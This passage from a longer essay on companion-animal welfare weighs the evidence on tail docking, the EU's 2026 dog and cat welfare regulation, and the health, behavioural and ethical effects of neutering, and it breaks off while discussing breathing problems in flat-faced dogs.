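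The table also includes a third estimate, from *The prevalence of tail injuries in working and non-working breed dogs* (Cameron, Lederer and colleagues, 2014), which used the records of 16 Scottish veterinary practices. Many of the working-breed dogs in that study were pets.

| Dogs | Injuries counted | Period | Dogs docked per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breeds, Great Britain (Diesel and colleagues) | Seen by a veterinarian | One year | About 500 |
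| Working breeds, Scotland (Cameron and colleagues) | Seen by a veterinarian | 2002 to early 2012 | About 232 |
| Working spaniels and hunt point retrievers, Scotland (Lederer) | Seen by a veterinarian | One season | 10 to 30 |
| Working spaniels and hunt point retrievers, Scotland (Lederer) | Any injury the owner reported | One season | 2 to 18 |

If only pain and injury count, docking is worthwhile when one injury is worse than all the dockings needed to prevent it. For dogs in general, an injury would have to be 500 times as bad as a docking, and a torn tail that heals in a few weeks is surely not. For a working spaniel, it might only have to be a few times as bad. Tails have little spare skin and heal poorly, and a wound that reopens every time the dog goes out could easily be that bad. By this measure, docking is worthwhile for some working spaniels but not for the average puppy.

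The figure of 500 covers a single year, but a dog may live for twelve. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would take about 42 amputations to prevent one injury over a dog's lifetime, which is still a lot. The true number is probably higher, because Pegram and colleagues found that older dogs have fewer injuries. The number for working dogs would also fall, since they face the risk over several seasons.

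The kind of injury matters more. In a later, smaller study by Lederer, only 10% to 12% of tail injuries were seen by a veterinarian, and most were to the tip of the tail. EFSA reports that 0.4% of the spaniels in the Scottish veterinary records had a tail amputated because of injury. At that rate, breeders would have to dock about 250 spaniels to prevent one amputation, even if docking always worked. Amputation is probably not 250 times harder on an adult than on a puppy, though defenders of docking are right that it is harder.

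Lederer's survey may also overstate the risk. It reached owners largely through shooting organizations, and people whose dogs had been hurt, or who wanted the law changed, had more reason to reply. Lederer compared the answers with those of members who had not replied at first, but both groups belonged to organizations with an interest in the result. Even if the true risk were half what the survey found, working spaniels would still be in far more danger than pets.

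A springer spaniel kept as a pet has a risk of tail injury much closer to the average dog's than to that of a springer that spends the winter pushing through gorse. Springers made up 3.9% of the injured dogs in Pegram and colleagues' study but only 1.8% of the comparison group, which puts their yearly risk of an injury that a veterinarian sees at about 0.5%.

### Scotland's exemption

In 2007, Scotland banned all docking without a medical reason. England and Wales made exceptions for certain working dogs, and country sports organizations wanted Scotland to do the same. The Scottish Government had promised to review the effects of its ban and commissioned Lederer's research for that purpose.

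The evidence gave these organizations some support. In the veterinary records, spaniels born after the ban were 2.3 times as likely to have had a tail injury as those born before it. The survey also showed a steep drop in the number of spaniels from Scotland, which suggests that some owners were buying docked puppies elsewhere. Lederer concluded that there might be grounds to review the complete ban, but ethical questions should be an important part of any review.

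In 2017 Scotland began to allow docking again, but only for spaniels and hunt point retrievers likely to work, and only up to a third of the tail. These limits fit the evidence well. Spaniels and hunt point retrievers had the highest risk in the survey, while terriers' risk was among the lowest, and docking by more than a third did not seem to give extra protection. Scotland did not exempt terriers, although breeders used to dock many of them.

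The rule is harder to apply because breeders dock puppies before anyone knows which will work. If only half of the docked puppies end up working, the number needed to dock doubles. A breeder who can charge more for docked puppies also has a financial incentive to expect that the whole litter will be used for shooting.

An ethical objection remains even if the predictions are right. Lederer cites the veterinarian David Morton, who questioned docking a dog to protect it from harm caused by how people use it. A spaniel, for example, loses part of its tail to make it safer for the dog when a shooter sends it into brambles. Defenders could reply that many spaniels love the work, and that keeping them out of thick cover would take away something they value. That is a reasonable defense of docking dogs that work, but it doesn't justify docking their littermates kept as pets.

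Pegram and colleagues later looked for a wider effect of the restrictions. Using records of 2.25 million dogs across the UK in 2019, they estimated the yearly risk of tail injury at 0.23%, the same as a decade earlier. If docking had been protecting many ordinary dogs, the risk should have risen as more dogs kept their tails. However, the records did not include which dogs had docked tails, and low-risk breeds such as French bulldogs had become more popular, which could have hidden a small rise.

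### The European Union's 2026 regulation

Regulation (EU) 2026/1818 is the first EU law on the welfare of dogs and cats, according to *The new EU rules on the welfare and traceability*, a presentation by Gavinelli (2026), who heads the European Commission's animal welfare unit. The European Parliament approved it in April by 558 votes to 35 (European Parliament, *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in May, and the two institutions signed it on June 17. The EU published it on August 10 (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Dogs and cats EU rules to ensure animal welfare and traceability*).

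Most of the regulation (European Parliament and Council, 2026) concerns how breeders, sellers and shelters keep and sell animals. It bans keeping dogs and cats in crates or cages except for limited purposes such as transport. Dogs older than eight weeks must get at least an hour outdoors or on a walk each day. Breeders who produce more than five litters a year, or keep more than five breeding females, need official approval. Sellers must microchip and register their dogs and cats, and buyers will be able to check the registration of animals advertised online. Importers must meet the same or equivalent welfare standards.

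Recital 56, part of the preamble that explains the law's reasons, covers surgery meant to change an animal's appearance or prevent certain behaviors. It names ear cropping, tail docking, claw removal and the cutting of vocal cords, and says these procedures cause pain and prevent innate behavior. Article 18 requires breeders, sellers and shelters to ensure that nobody performs such "mutilations" on their animals without a medical indication. The definition of mutilation excludes neutering. When surgery is medically indicated, a veterinarian must perform it with anesthesia and prolonged pain relief, and record the reason in a document that stays with the animal when it changes hands.

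Hunting groups in Scotland had sought an exemption for working dogs, and some EU countries already had one. When Lederer wrote, Germany allowed docking for hunting dogs and Denmark allowed it for five gundog breeds. The EU's Article 18 does not exempt working dogs from its rule on mutilations. Member states may exempt dogs intended for military, police or customs work from the ban on painful handling, which covers devices such as prong collars, but this exemption does not cover docking.

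However, Article 18 allows a medical indication to be preventive, even when the sole purpose is "preventing their injury." This could exempt some hunting dogs. A veterinarian might argue that a spaniel puppy bound for a shooting estate has a medical need for a shorter tail, and could cite Lederer's figures in support. Recital 56 suggests a stricter reading because it rules out preventive surgery unless the veterinarian identifies a medical indication that justifies it. It is unclear whether a puppy's future work can count as one. If veterinarians accept any breeder's word that a litter will work, the exception could permit much of the docking the rule was meant to stop.

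The rules on shows give a breeder who wants a short tail for the show ring less reason to call a puppy a working dog. Recital 42 notes that success at shows affects dogs' prices, and that mutilations can help a breeder win. Article 19 therefore requires organizers of aesthetic shows to exclude dogs whose mutilations have altered their physical characteristics. The regulation defines a mutilation as an intervention without a therapeutic or diagnostic purpose, so a dog that lost its tail after an accident could still compete, but one docked to prevent future injuries apparently could not, even if the docking was legal.

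Article 18 applies only to "operators," the people or organizations that place dogs or cats on the market and are responsible for a breeding or selling establishment, a shelter, or animals in foster homes. They don't have to be large businesses or make a profit. A household that breeds puppies for sale counts, and the rule on mutilations covers even breeders who sell no more than two litters a year. But someone who occasionally gives puppies to relatives or neighbors, without advertising them online, is generally not covered.

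Article 18 does not cover ordinary pet owners either. This matters little for tail docking, because puppies are docked at a few days old, when the breeder usually still has them. But an owner could buy a puppy with natural ears and have them cropped, or have an adult cat declawed, without breaking the article. National law would have to prohibit this, as it already does in some member states. The regulation lets countries keep or adopt stricter rules as long as these do not disrupt trade within the EU.

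The regulation entered into force at the end of August 2026, 20 days after publication, and generally applies two years later. BILL, a legislation tracker, lists the housing and health rules and breeder approval as starting after five years, but does not list the rule on mutilations among the delayed parts. Breeders can therefore expect the limits on docking and cropping to apply from late August 2028. People who sell or give away animals have until 2030 to meet the microchipping and registration rules. Other owners have until 2036 for dogs and 2041 for cats.

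## Neutering dogs and cats

Neutering is the most common operation veterinarians in the United Kingdom perform on dogs and cats, according to *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering*. About 64% of dogs in the United States have been neutered, according to Canine Chronicle's *New Study Compares Health Effects of Spay, Castration, Vasectomy and Ovary-Sparing Spay*. Neutering permanently removes healthy parts of the body, as docking and declawing do, but unlike them it can protect the animal from serious disease and prevent unwanted litters.

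Owners neuter dogs and cats to prevent litters, prevent disease and make the animals easier to live with. The evidence that neutering achieves these aims is much better for some than for others, and it differs by sex and species.

### What happens when the hormones stop

Castration removes the testicles, and spaying removes the ovaries and often the uterus. The testicles and ovaries, or gonads, produce sperm and eggs, but they also make most of the body's sex hormones, including testosterone and estradiol.

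Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe (2018) explain in *Beyond Castration and Culling* how the brain controls the gonads. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH). GnRH makes the pituitary gland release two more hormones, which ripen eggs and trigger ovulation in females and make the testes produce sperm and testosterone in males.

Sex hormones in the blood normally restrain the hypothalamus and pituitary. Without gonads this restraint disappears, and luteinizing hormone (LH), which the pituitary produces, rises to very high levels. Guimarães, Barreto and Apparício (2026), in *Exploring behavioral outcomes of gonadectomy in pets*, review research that links high LH to mental decline in old dogs, but they consider neutering's effect on this decline unclear.

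Sex hormones also act on muscle, bone and metabolism. In a growing dog, they help close the growth plates, the areas near the ends of the leg bones where growth occurs. If a puppy is neutered before puberty, its legs keep growing for longer, which may change the angles of its joints.

### Joint disease and cancer

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the veterinary hospital of the University of California, Davis. *Neutering Dogs* (Torres de la Riva, Hart and colleagues, 2013) used the records of 759 golden retrievers aged one to eight to compare intact dogs with dogs neutered before their first birthday and dogs neutered later. The study checked that any illness in a neutered dog had begun after the surgery.

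Hip dysplasia, a poorly fitting hip joint, affected 10.3% of the early-neutered males and 5.1% of the intact males. None of the 265 intact dogs had torn the cranial cruciate ligament, which steadies the knee, but about 22 of the 345 early-neutered dogs had. Lymphosarcoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, was about three times as common in early-neutered males as in intact ones. Hemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, affected 7.4% of late-neutered females and 1.6% of intact females.

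The hemangiosarcoma percentages are based on about five cases in late-neutered females and two in intact females. The estimated rate was six times higher in the late-neutered females, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 31. The evidence on knee injuries is more convincing because there were more cases and they occurred in both sexes.

The same group then looked at other breeds in *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs* (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020). They used about 15 years of records for most breeds and sorted dogs by age at neutering. The table shows some of the largest differences they found in joint disorders (hip dysplasia, elbow dysplasia or a torn cruciate ligament).

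| Dogs | Joint disorder if intact | Joint disorder if neutered before six months |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever, male | 5% | 25% |
| Golden retriever, female | 4% | 18% |
| German shepherd, male | 6% | 19% |
| German shepherd, female | 5% | 20% |
| Australian cattle dog, female | 2% | 15% |

Most breeds showed no such pattern. Small dogs such as Chihuahuas and dachshunds had no clear increase in joint disorders, and neither did Great Danes. Cancer risk also varied by breed. Male boxers neutered before the age of two had a cancer rate of 32%, compared with 17% for intact males, and female golden retrievers spayed at any age had more cancers than intact females.

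Owners chose whether to neuter the dogs in these studies, and owners who neuter may differ in other ways. The intact dogs were also younger at their last visit (females averaged 4.7 years, against 5.7 for spayed females), so they had had less time to fall ill. The team adjusted for this age difference, and the gap in joint disease remained when they looked only at golden retrievers, Labradors and German shepherds seen at eight or older.

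Some of the groups were small, such as the 35 neutered Irish wolfhounds, so finding no increase in their joint disorders is weak evidence that neutering is safe for them. With so many breeds, ages and diseases to compare, a few differences will also look significant by chance. The joint results for big breeds are the most believable, because the differences are large, appear in both sexes and have a plausible biological explanation. *Assisting decision-making on age of neutering for German Short/Wirehaired Pointer, Mastiff, Newfoundland* (Hart, Thigpen and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 40 breeds and also reports higher joint risks in mixed-breed dogs over 20 kilograms.

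For a large dog, this is a good reason to wait. Hart and colleagues suggest neutering male golden retrievers after one year and German shepherds after two. Waiting means managing an intact dog for longer, so an owner who knows the risk and still neuters a German shepherd at five months is probably putting convenience first.

### Uterine infections, tumors and longer lives

Bitches have more to gain from neutering because they are at risk of pyometra. EFSA cites a 24% risk by the age of ten, which is on the low side. *The Views of the UK Public* gives 15.2% by four and more than 50% by ten. Hart and colleagues found pyometra in only a few percent of the intact females of most breeds, but they last saw many of those dogs long before old age. On either estimate, much of the risk comes later in life, so the owner of a large bitch can let her finish growing before neutering her and still avoid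 most of it.

Preventing mammary tumors is a less certain reason to spay. *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering* puts the risk at 3.4%, falling to under 0.5% with spaying before puberty, but also cites a systematic review whose results ranged from protection to no effect. Urfer and Kaeberlein (2019), in *Desexing Dogs*, list a lower risk of mammary tumors among the consistent findings, while Torres de la Riva and colleagues call the evidence weak. The Davis studies cannot settle this because mammary cancer typically appears at around age ten, and most of their dogs left the records years earlier.

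Spaying also causes some disease. Among Doberman pinschers spayed before six months of age, 25% became incontinent, although many other breeds had few or no cases. Neutered dogs of both sexes have a higher risk of obesity.

Male dogs have less to gain. Castration prevents testicular tumors and the benign prostate enlargement common in older males. But Torres de la Riva and colleagues cite a study in which neutered males had prostate cancer, a much rarer disease, about four times as often as intact males. A dog can also be castrated later, if his prostate becomes enlarged.

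Supporters of neutering often point out that neutered dogs live longer. *The Views of the UK Public* reports a gain in life expectancy of 26.3% for females and 13.8% for males. Urfer and Kaeberlein find the advantage consistent in females but inconsistent in males.

Part of the gain in lifespan may come from how researchers count. Imagine 100 puppies whose owners all plan to neuter them at one year. Ten die in accidents at six months, and the other 90 are neutered and live to twelve years. The intact dogs lived half a year on average and the neutered dogs twelve years, although the surgery did nothing to lengthen their lives. A fair comparison must start at the same age for both groups and count each dog's time before surgery as intact. Owners who pay for neutering may also pay for other care, such as vaccines and dental work, and keep their dogs off the road.

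Dogs that live longer have more time to get cancer, so a higher share of cancer deaths among neutered dogs does not by itself show that neutering causes cancer. But *The Views of the UK Public* cites one study that found more cancers and immune diseases in neutered dogs even after controlling for age. In females, neutering prevents a common and sometimes fatal infection, which would explain at least some of the extra years of life. It is much less clear that neutering lengthens the lives of males.

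### Does neutering make dogs easier to live with?

Castration often reduces behavior that depends on testosterone. In research that Guimarães and colleagues review, mounting, roaming or urine marking fell by more than half in over 60% of dogs. In one older study, roaming fell by about 90%. Results vary because dogs also mount in play or under stress and roam to explore. Testosterone influences how male dogs' brains develop early in life, so a dog castrated as an adult may keep lifting his leg. Spaying does not seem to change how often females mark.

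Many owners also hope neutering will make their dog calmer or less aggressive, but the evidence for this is poor. Castration seems to reduce fights between males, but it may not affect aggression that comes from fear or guarding territory. In one survey in the review, 36% of castrated males were aggressive, compared with 20% of intact males, as were 29% of spayed females, compared with 16% of intact females.

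Those figures do not show that neutering makes dogs aggressive, because owners may choose it, like declawing, for animals that are already difficult. The share of aggressive dogs that were neutered also varied with local habits, from 7% in Kingston to 56% in San Francisco.

In *Behavioural risks in female dogs with minimal lifetime exposure to gonadal hormones*, Starling, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) avoided part of this problem by leaving out dogs spayed to manage their behavior. Among the remaining 8,981 spayed females, ten behaviors, most of them unwelcome, were less common in dogs that had kept their ovaries for more of their lives, but chewing and howling were more common. The study still relied on owners' reports, and owners chose when to spay.

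A better design follows the same dogs over time. Palestrini, Mazzola and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of Gonadectomy on Canine Behavior*, interviewed the owners of 48 neutered and 48 intact dogs at the start and nine months later. They found no significant change in weight or eating behavior, but only 15 of the neutered dogs were male, too few to detect modest effects. A large randomized trial of neutering would be much more informative.

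Owners' satisfaction is mixed too. *Self-reports of Dutch dog owners on received professional advice* covers 137 owners who had castrated a dog to correct its behavior. About 72% were completely or largely satisfied with the result of this irreversible surgery, but 20% were completely dissatisfied.

In the European Union and Australasia, owners of male dogs can try out the effects of castration before choosing surgery. A veterinarian places an implant under the dog's skin, which releases deslorelin, a drug that acts like GnRH. The constant high dose overstimulates the pituitary until it stops responding, and the dog becomes infertile and behaves as if castrated for at least six or twelve months. If the behavior doesn't improve, the owner can let the implant wear off. Repeated implants cost more than surgery and probably carry the same long-term health risks, since they suppress the same hormones.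 But where a trial is available, irreversible surgery without one is hard to justify if the owner's only aim is better behavior.

### Preventing unwanted litters

Neutering was little known in the United States at the start of the twentieth century. *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water* (Dawson, Howell and colleagues, 2019) traces its rise to the early 1970s, when stray dogs attracted public attention and the first subsidized clinic opened. Millions of puppies still enter shelters and rescue organizations each year. One dog's operation is a small harm compared with the several deaths that can result when a litter ends up in a shelter, either of the puppies or of older dogs that lose a possible home to them.

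American shelters kill far fewer animals than they did in the 1970s, and neutering probably contributed. But adoption programs, leash laws and attitudes to pets also changed over those decades. Urfer and Kaeberlein found no evidence that neutering affects the number of companion or shelter dogs, though spaying free-roaming females does reduce the number of free-roaming dogs. Dog populations are hard to count and many things affect them at once, so this finding does not show that owners could stop neutering without consequences.

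Each spayed female is one fewer dog that can have puppies, but castrating most of the males in a free-roaming population may achieve very little, because the few left intact can mate with all the females. Palmer, Pedersen and Sandøe report a common view that nearly every male would need sterilizing before the population fell noticeably.

A country can leave most of its dogs intact and still have few strays. Torres de la Riva and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which 99% of 461 dogs were intact, and Sweden has few stray dogs. Swedish owners evidently prevent litters with leashes, fences and supervision. These are forms of accommodation, and they work only if most owners keep them up, so spaying is much more reliable where many dogs run loose.

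Widespread neutering also affects which dogs breed. Dawson and colleagues argue that responsible owners choose friendly dogs, raise them well and then neuter them, which leaves breeding to show breeders, commercial breeders and careless owners. They propose keeping some promising pets intact until adulthood and breeding from those that turn out to be good companions. They acknowledge this could cause more unplanned litters, and nobody has tested whether the benefit would outweigh them.

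### Sterilizing a dog without removing its hormones

A surgeon can make a dog permanently infertile without removing its gonads, which then keep producing hormones. A vasectomy cuts and seals the tubes that carry sperm but leaves the testicles, and an ovary-sparing spay removes the uterus but leaves the ovaries. A vasectomy prevents litters just as well as castration does, so that goal cannot explain why castration is the usual choice.

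Preventing disease partly explains why vets remove the ovaries or testicles instead of leaving them in place. An ovary-sparing spay prevents pyometra if the surgeon leaves no uterine tissue behind, but it does not protect against ovarian tumors or reduce the risk of mammary tumors, and the bitch still comes into heat. A vasectomized dog can still get testicular tumors and an enlarged prostate, and he may still roam.

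Custom also affects which operation an animal gets. AKC's *Hormone preserving sterilization* says that the AVMA approves both alternatives but that only a few veterinarians perform them. Owners may never hear of them, and clinics have little reason to learn operations that clients do not request. Kutzler (2020), in *Gonad-Sparing Surgical Sterilization in Dogs*, notes that surgeons can perform them on young puppies without interfering with puberty. A shelter could therefore sterilize a puppy before adoption and let its new owner decide later whether to remove the gonads.

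RCVS Knowledge's *Vasectomy and ovary-sparing spay in dogs* (2023) summarizes the first study to compare these operations with ordinary neutering. Zink, Delgado and Stella collected owners' reports on 6,018 dogs. Dogs that had kept their hormones for longer had lower odds of general health problems and of both problem and nuisance behavior. But the sample included only 58 vasectomized males and 159 females with an ovary-sparing spay, and few direct comparisons between these dogs and neutered ones showed significant differences.

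The survey had other weaknesses. Zink and colleagues recruited owners through an organization that promotes responsible dog breeding, whose followers may favor intact dogs. Owners reported past illnesses from memory, the groups differed in age, and some dogs may have had their gonads removed because they were already ill. The results give owners a reason to ask about the alternatives, but they do not show that the alternatives are healthier.

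The reasons owners give do not match the evidence well either. *The Views of the UK Public* reports a survey in which 451 people rated reasons for neutering. Preventing reproductive disease was among the top reasons for both male and female dogs, although the medical case is much weaker for males. Better behavior did not make the top three for dogs. Respondents may have believed what they had heard about health, or they may have favored disease prevention because it is a more respectable reason than stopping a dog from mounting visitors' legs. A veterinarian could learn more by offering a vasectomy, because an owner who turns it down on the grounds that the dog would still mark and roam is choosing castration to change the dog's behavior.

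### Why cats are different

The case for routine neutering is stronger for cats than for dogs. Many cats go outdoors alone, where their owners cannot stop them mating, and a leash is rarely practical. Intact males roam, fight over females and spread disease through bites. *The Views of the UK Public* reports that intact cats are 3.5 times as likely as neutered cats to have feline immunodeficiency virus and 4.5 times as likely to have feline leukemia virus. Spaying prevents pyometra, a uterine infection, and lowers the risk of mammary tumors, which are more often malignant in cats than in dogs.

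*The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering* also cites average lifespans 62% longer in castrated male cats and 39% longer in spayed females. As with dogs, neutering may not explain the whole difference, since kittens that die young usually die intact and owners who neuter may take better care of their cats. But the difference is large, and fewer fights and infections would explain a good part of it. The main drawback is a higher risk of obesity, which can lead to diabetes.

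In cats, the benefit of neutering often comes from removing the hormones. A vasectomized tomcat would father no kittens but would still roam and fight. In *Veterinarian attitudes towards immunocontraceptive use in cats*, a 2026 survey of 122 veterinarians, mostly in Australasia, 115 chose only castration as their preferred method for males, a preference that makes more sense for cats than for dogs.

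Some of this reasoning does not apply to a male cat that lives alone indoors. He will not meet rivals or females, and his owner may want him neutered mainly to avoid the smell of his urine. An unspayed indoor female still risks pyometra, and she may spend much of the breeding season calling for a mate. The British Veterinary Association's 2006 policy made a similar distinction between male and female dogs. It strongly supported routine neutering for cats and female dogs but advised a case-by-case decision for male dogs.

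### Norway's stricter rule

Norwegian law, in contrast to American practice, generally prohibits neutering a healthy dog. Parliament passed the current Animal Welfare Act almost unanimously, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *New Animal Welfare Act* (2009). Section 9 forbids surgery and the removal of body parts without a justifiable reason based on the animal's health. Veterinary Practice's *Canine neutering legal aspects* quotes a further clause that permits castration "when it is necessary for animal welfare reasons or other specific reasons."

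Torunn Knævelsrud of the Norwegian Food Safety Authority told Science Norway that without a medical reason, neutering "is not the dog's need." She thinks it can never replace good training. Neutering pets is the default in the United States, but in Norway an owner needs a reason to do it.

Norway's rule exempts guide dogs and some other working dogs, and veterinarians may now accept serious behavior problems as grounds for castration. The guide dog exemption serves a human need, though a much more important one than keeping carpets clean. The rule depends on owners who can keep intact dogs apart, so it would be harder to apply where there are many strays.

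Swedish practice shows that such restraint can exist without a ban. *Unwanted Desires* (Corr, Sandøe and Palmer, 2017) reports that castrating a male dog without a medical reason was illegal in Sweden until 1988. The Swedish Veterinary Association's companion-animal section still rejected routine neutering of dogs in 2011. If the ban ended in 1988, *The Views of the UK Public* seems to be out of date in listing Sweden among the countries that still require a medical reason.

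### A dog that will never breed

Palmer, Corr and Sandøe (2012), in *Inconvenient Desires*, asked whether routine neutering is defensible when uncontrolled breeding is not a concern. This condition sets aside the best argument for neutering and leaves the animal's own interests and the owner's convenience to consider.

In their 2017 paper, Corr and colleagues apply two ethical approaches to dogs that are always under control outdoors. The first is utilitarian. Surgery causes some pain and stress, so its benefits must outweigh them. Bitches may benefit enough through better health, but Corr and colleagues think most male dogs do not, because castration raises their risk of some cancers.

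The lost pleasures of mating and raising young count for little if a pet would never get to mate anyway, and an intact male may want something he cannot have. Corr and colleagues accept that a neutered dog without that frustration is better off than an intact dog with it. This is a good reason for castration only if the dog is noticeably frustrated, and many confined males may not be. It also depends on treating the owner's control of the dog's life as fixed and changing the dog to fit it.

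The second approach is based on rights. The philosopher David Boonin argues that neutering harms an animal and so needs justification. Rights theorists do not usually accept benefits to others as a justification for harming an individual. Boonin makes an exception where neutering prevents the birth of many miserable offspring, but that exception does not cover a dog that will never breed.

A right to bodily integrity leads to a similar conclusion. Removing a cancerous testicle is acceptable because the dog would presumably agree if he could. Some women at high risk of cancer choose to have healthy breasts removed, but they know the risk and make the decision themselves. Corr and colleagues think a similar argument could justify neutering some bitches, but not most males. Asking what a patient would have chosen is risky when the person answering gains from the surgery, as the history of sterilizing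 disabled people shows.

Castration usually weakens or removes the desire to mate as well as the ability. In their paper on fertility drugs, Palmer and colleagues distinguish two views of whether this harms the animal. If welfare consists only of experiences, a dog that no longer wants to mate does not suffer from being unable to. If welfare also includes natural behavior, the dog has lost something even though he never misses it. So a dog's lack of complaint afterwards is weak evidence that the surgery did him no harm.

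In *Complete bollocks*, Badman-King (2018) defends routine neutering, drawing on fieldwork in Romania, where many people dislike the practice and stray dogs are a serious problem. He argues first that even well-guarded pets sometimes mate, so owners can never rule out a litter. Second, owners share an international responsibility to reduce overpopulation. Third, an owner who keeps a fertile animal from breeding has to confine it more closely, which reduces its freedom.

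The risk in the first argument is real, but its size matters. It may justify sterilizing a dog that can get out through a broken fence and do little to justify sterilizing one that never leaves its owner's side. The second argument is strong in Romania and weaker elsewhere, since castrating a dog in Oslo does not directly prevent births in Bucharest. It could still help if the owner would otherwise have bred puppies and the people who would have bought them adopt strays instead.

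The third argument is the most persuasive. A dog that can run in the park all year may well have a better life than an intact dog on a short leash. But a vasectomy would fully address the concern behind the first argument and partly address the concern behind the third. An owner worried only about puppies could give a vasectomized dog more freedom, though a dog that still chases females may need the leash anyway. Badman-King's case for sterilization is therefore stronger than his case for removing the gonads of every male dog.

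### The exception in European law

The European Union's *Regulation on the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* (2026) excludes neutering from its definition of mutilation (Article 4(24)) without resolving these arguments. A breeder therefore needs a medical reason to remove a puppy's tail, but this rule does not require one for neutering.

There are good practical reasons for the exception. Shelters need to sterilize large numbers of animals before rehoming them. If every operation needed an individual medical reason, many shelters would have to release fertile cats and dogs or keep them longer. One of the regulation's recitals also links uncontrolled breeding to animal suffering, and neutering prevents breeding more reliably than a buyer's promise not to breed the animal. Spaying also protects females from pyometra, whereas ear cropping offers dogs very little protection.

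The main objection is that the exception permits more than these reasons justify. One of the regulation's objections to cosmetic operations is that they prevent innate behavior, and neutering does too. The regulation also bases welfare on five domains, including behavioral interactions and mental state as well as health. By that standard, castrating a confined male dog for convenience deserves some of the same scrutiny as docking his tail.

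The exception also doesn't discourage very early surgery. Dawson and colleagues describe a growing trend for breeders to neuter puppies before selling them. This protects the breeder's bloodline and saves the buyer a decision, but golden retrievers and German shepherds are then neutered at the age when the apparent risk to their joints is highest.

A narrower exception could keep most of the benefits. It could let shelters sterilize their animals and let veterinarians routinely neuter cats and spay female dogs, while requiring breeders to wait until large dogs have grown before neutering them. For a healthy male dog, it could require the veterinarian to discuss a vasectomy or a trial implant before castrating him. These rules would be harder to enforce than a blanket exception, and some owners would put off the surgery and end up with a litter.

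## Breeding for appearance: flat-faced dogs

A breeder who chooses which dogs mate can change all of their descendants, whereas neutering changes only one animal. The English bulldog began as a muscular, athletic dog that people set on bulls for sport, built much like today's Staffordshire bull terrier. Britain banned bull-baiting in 1835, and by the end of the century the bulldog had become a show dog. *English Bulldogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022) reports that breeders in the 1890s followed a new breed standard and show-ring fashion, and quickly gave the dog a shorter face, a jutting lower jaw, a heavier body and bowed front legs. Critics at the time called the new bulldog "delicate" and "degenerate," and complained of its noisy breathing, trouble with heat and exercise, and short life.

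Those complaints are more than a century old, but flat-faced dogs, technically called brachycephalic (short-skulled), have never been more popular. The French bulldog has been the American Kennel Club's most registered breed since 2022, according to *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds*, and in the United Kingdom it rose from fourteenth place in 2013 to third in 2024.

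Unlike declawing and debarking, which make an animal less trouble to keep, breeding a dog for a flat face makes it more trouble. The owner gets the pleasure of looking at the dog, but also veterinary bills and a pet that cannot walk far in summer.

### How a short skull blocks the airway

In flat-faced dogs, a mutation changes how bones at the base of the skull grow, which makes the face much shorter. Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015) explain in *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* that the soft tissue inside does not shrink to match, so the tongue, the tonsils and the soft palate (the flap at the back of the roof of the mouth) are too big for the space. The turbinates, the scrolls of bone and moist tissue that fill the nose, keep growing after the middle of the face has stopped, until they press against each other and block the air. Many of these dogs also have nostrils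 that are little more than slits.

A dog with a narrow airway has to suck harder to get the same amount of air. The suction pulls on the walls of the airway, and over time the larynx can start to collapse inward, which narrows the airway further. Vets call the condition brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS. Affected dogs snort, tire quickly and sometimes faint. The suction also affects the gut, so many of them gag, regurgitate or vomit. Signs are often severe by the age of one, and excitement can bring on a crisis as easily as fear.

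Dogs barely sweat, so they cool themselves mainly by panting, which evaporates water from the nose, mouth and tongue. A dog with a cramped nose and a blocked throat moves less air over less surface, and panting itself produces heat. On a warm day, panting harder can make the dog hotter, and it can die of heat stroke.

Sleep is difficult because the muscles that hold the throat open relax. Some bulldogs repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, as people with sleep apnea do. Others learn to sleep sitting up, or with a toy in their mouth to keep it open.

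### How short is too short?

Packer and colleagues measured flatness with the craniofacial ratio, which is the length of the muzzle divided by the length of the cranium:

craniofacial ratio = muzzle length ÷ cranial length

Anyone with a soft tape measure can work out a dog's ratio of muzzle length to cranium length. The muzzle runs from the tip of the nose to the stop, the point between the inner corners of the eyes. The cranium runs from the stop over the top of the head to the bony bump at the back. If a pug has a muzzle of 1.2 cm and a cranium of 15 cm, its ratio is 1.2 ÷ 15 = 0.08, which was the typical figure for pugs in the study. With the same cranium, a dog would need a muzzle of 4.5 cm to reach 0.3 and 7.5 cm to reach 0.5. A boxer in the study had a ratio of 0.35.

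The team first measured 700 dogs of 97 breeds that came to a referral hospital, 70 of which had BOAS. More than 80% of dogs with a ratio under 0.1 had it, and no dog with a ratio of 0.5 or more did. The curve they fitted to these results gives a dog of no particular breed with a 20 cm neck a 69% chance of BOAS at a ratio of 0.1 and 31% at 0.2. The odds fall from about 2.2 to about 0.45, or to roughly a fifth. The last two rows of the table follow from the model's assumption that each further step of 0.1 cuts the odds by the same factor.

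| Craniofacial ratio | Predicted chance of BOAS |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.3 | about 8% |
| 0.4 | about 2% |

A slightly longer muzzle lowers the risk a lot for the flattest-faced dogs but hardly changes it for those with the longest muzzles. Breed and weight also affect the risk. The flattest-faced pugs had a predicted risk of 95%, and the longest-nosed, at 0.21, still had 48%. Being slightly overweight raised an average pug's risk from 93% to 98%.

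Half of the 70 cases had a full diagnosis under anesthesia. The team identified the rest using both narrow nostrils and owners' answers about the dog's breathing. Flat-faced dogs tend to have narrow nostrils, so this could have exaggerated the link. A second study avoided this problem by having a veterinarian examine 154 flat-faced dogs, mostly from breeders, before and after a five-minute walk. The curve was almost the same, at 68% and 32%, although the veterinarian could see how flat each dog's face was.

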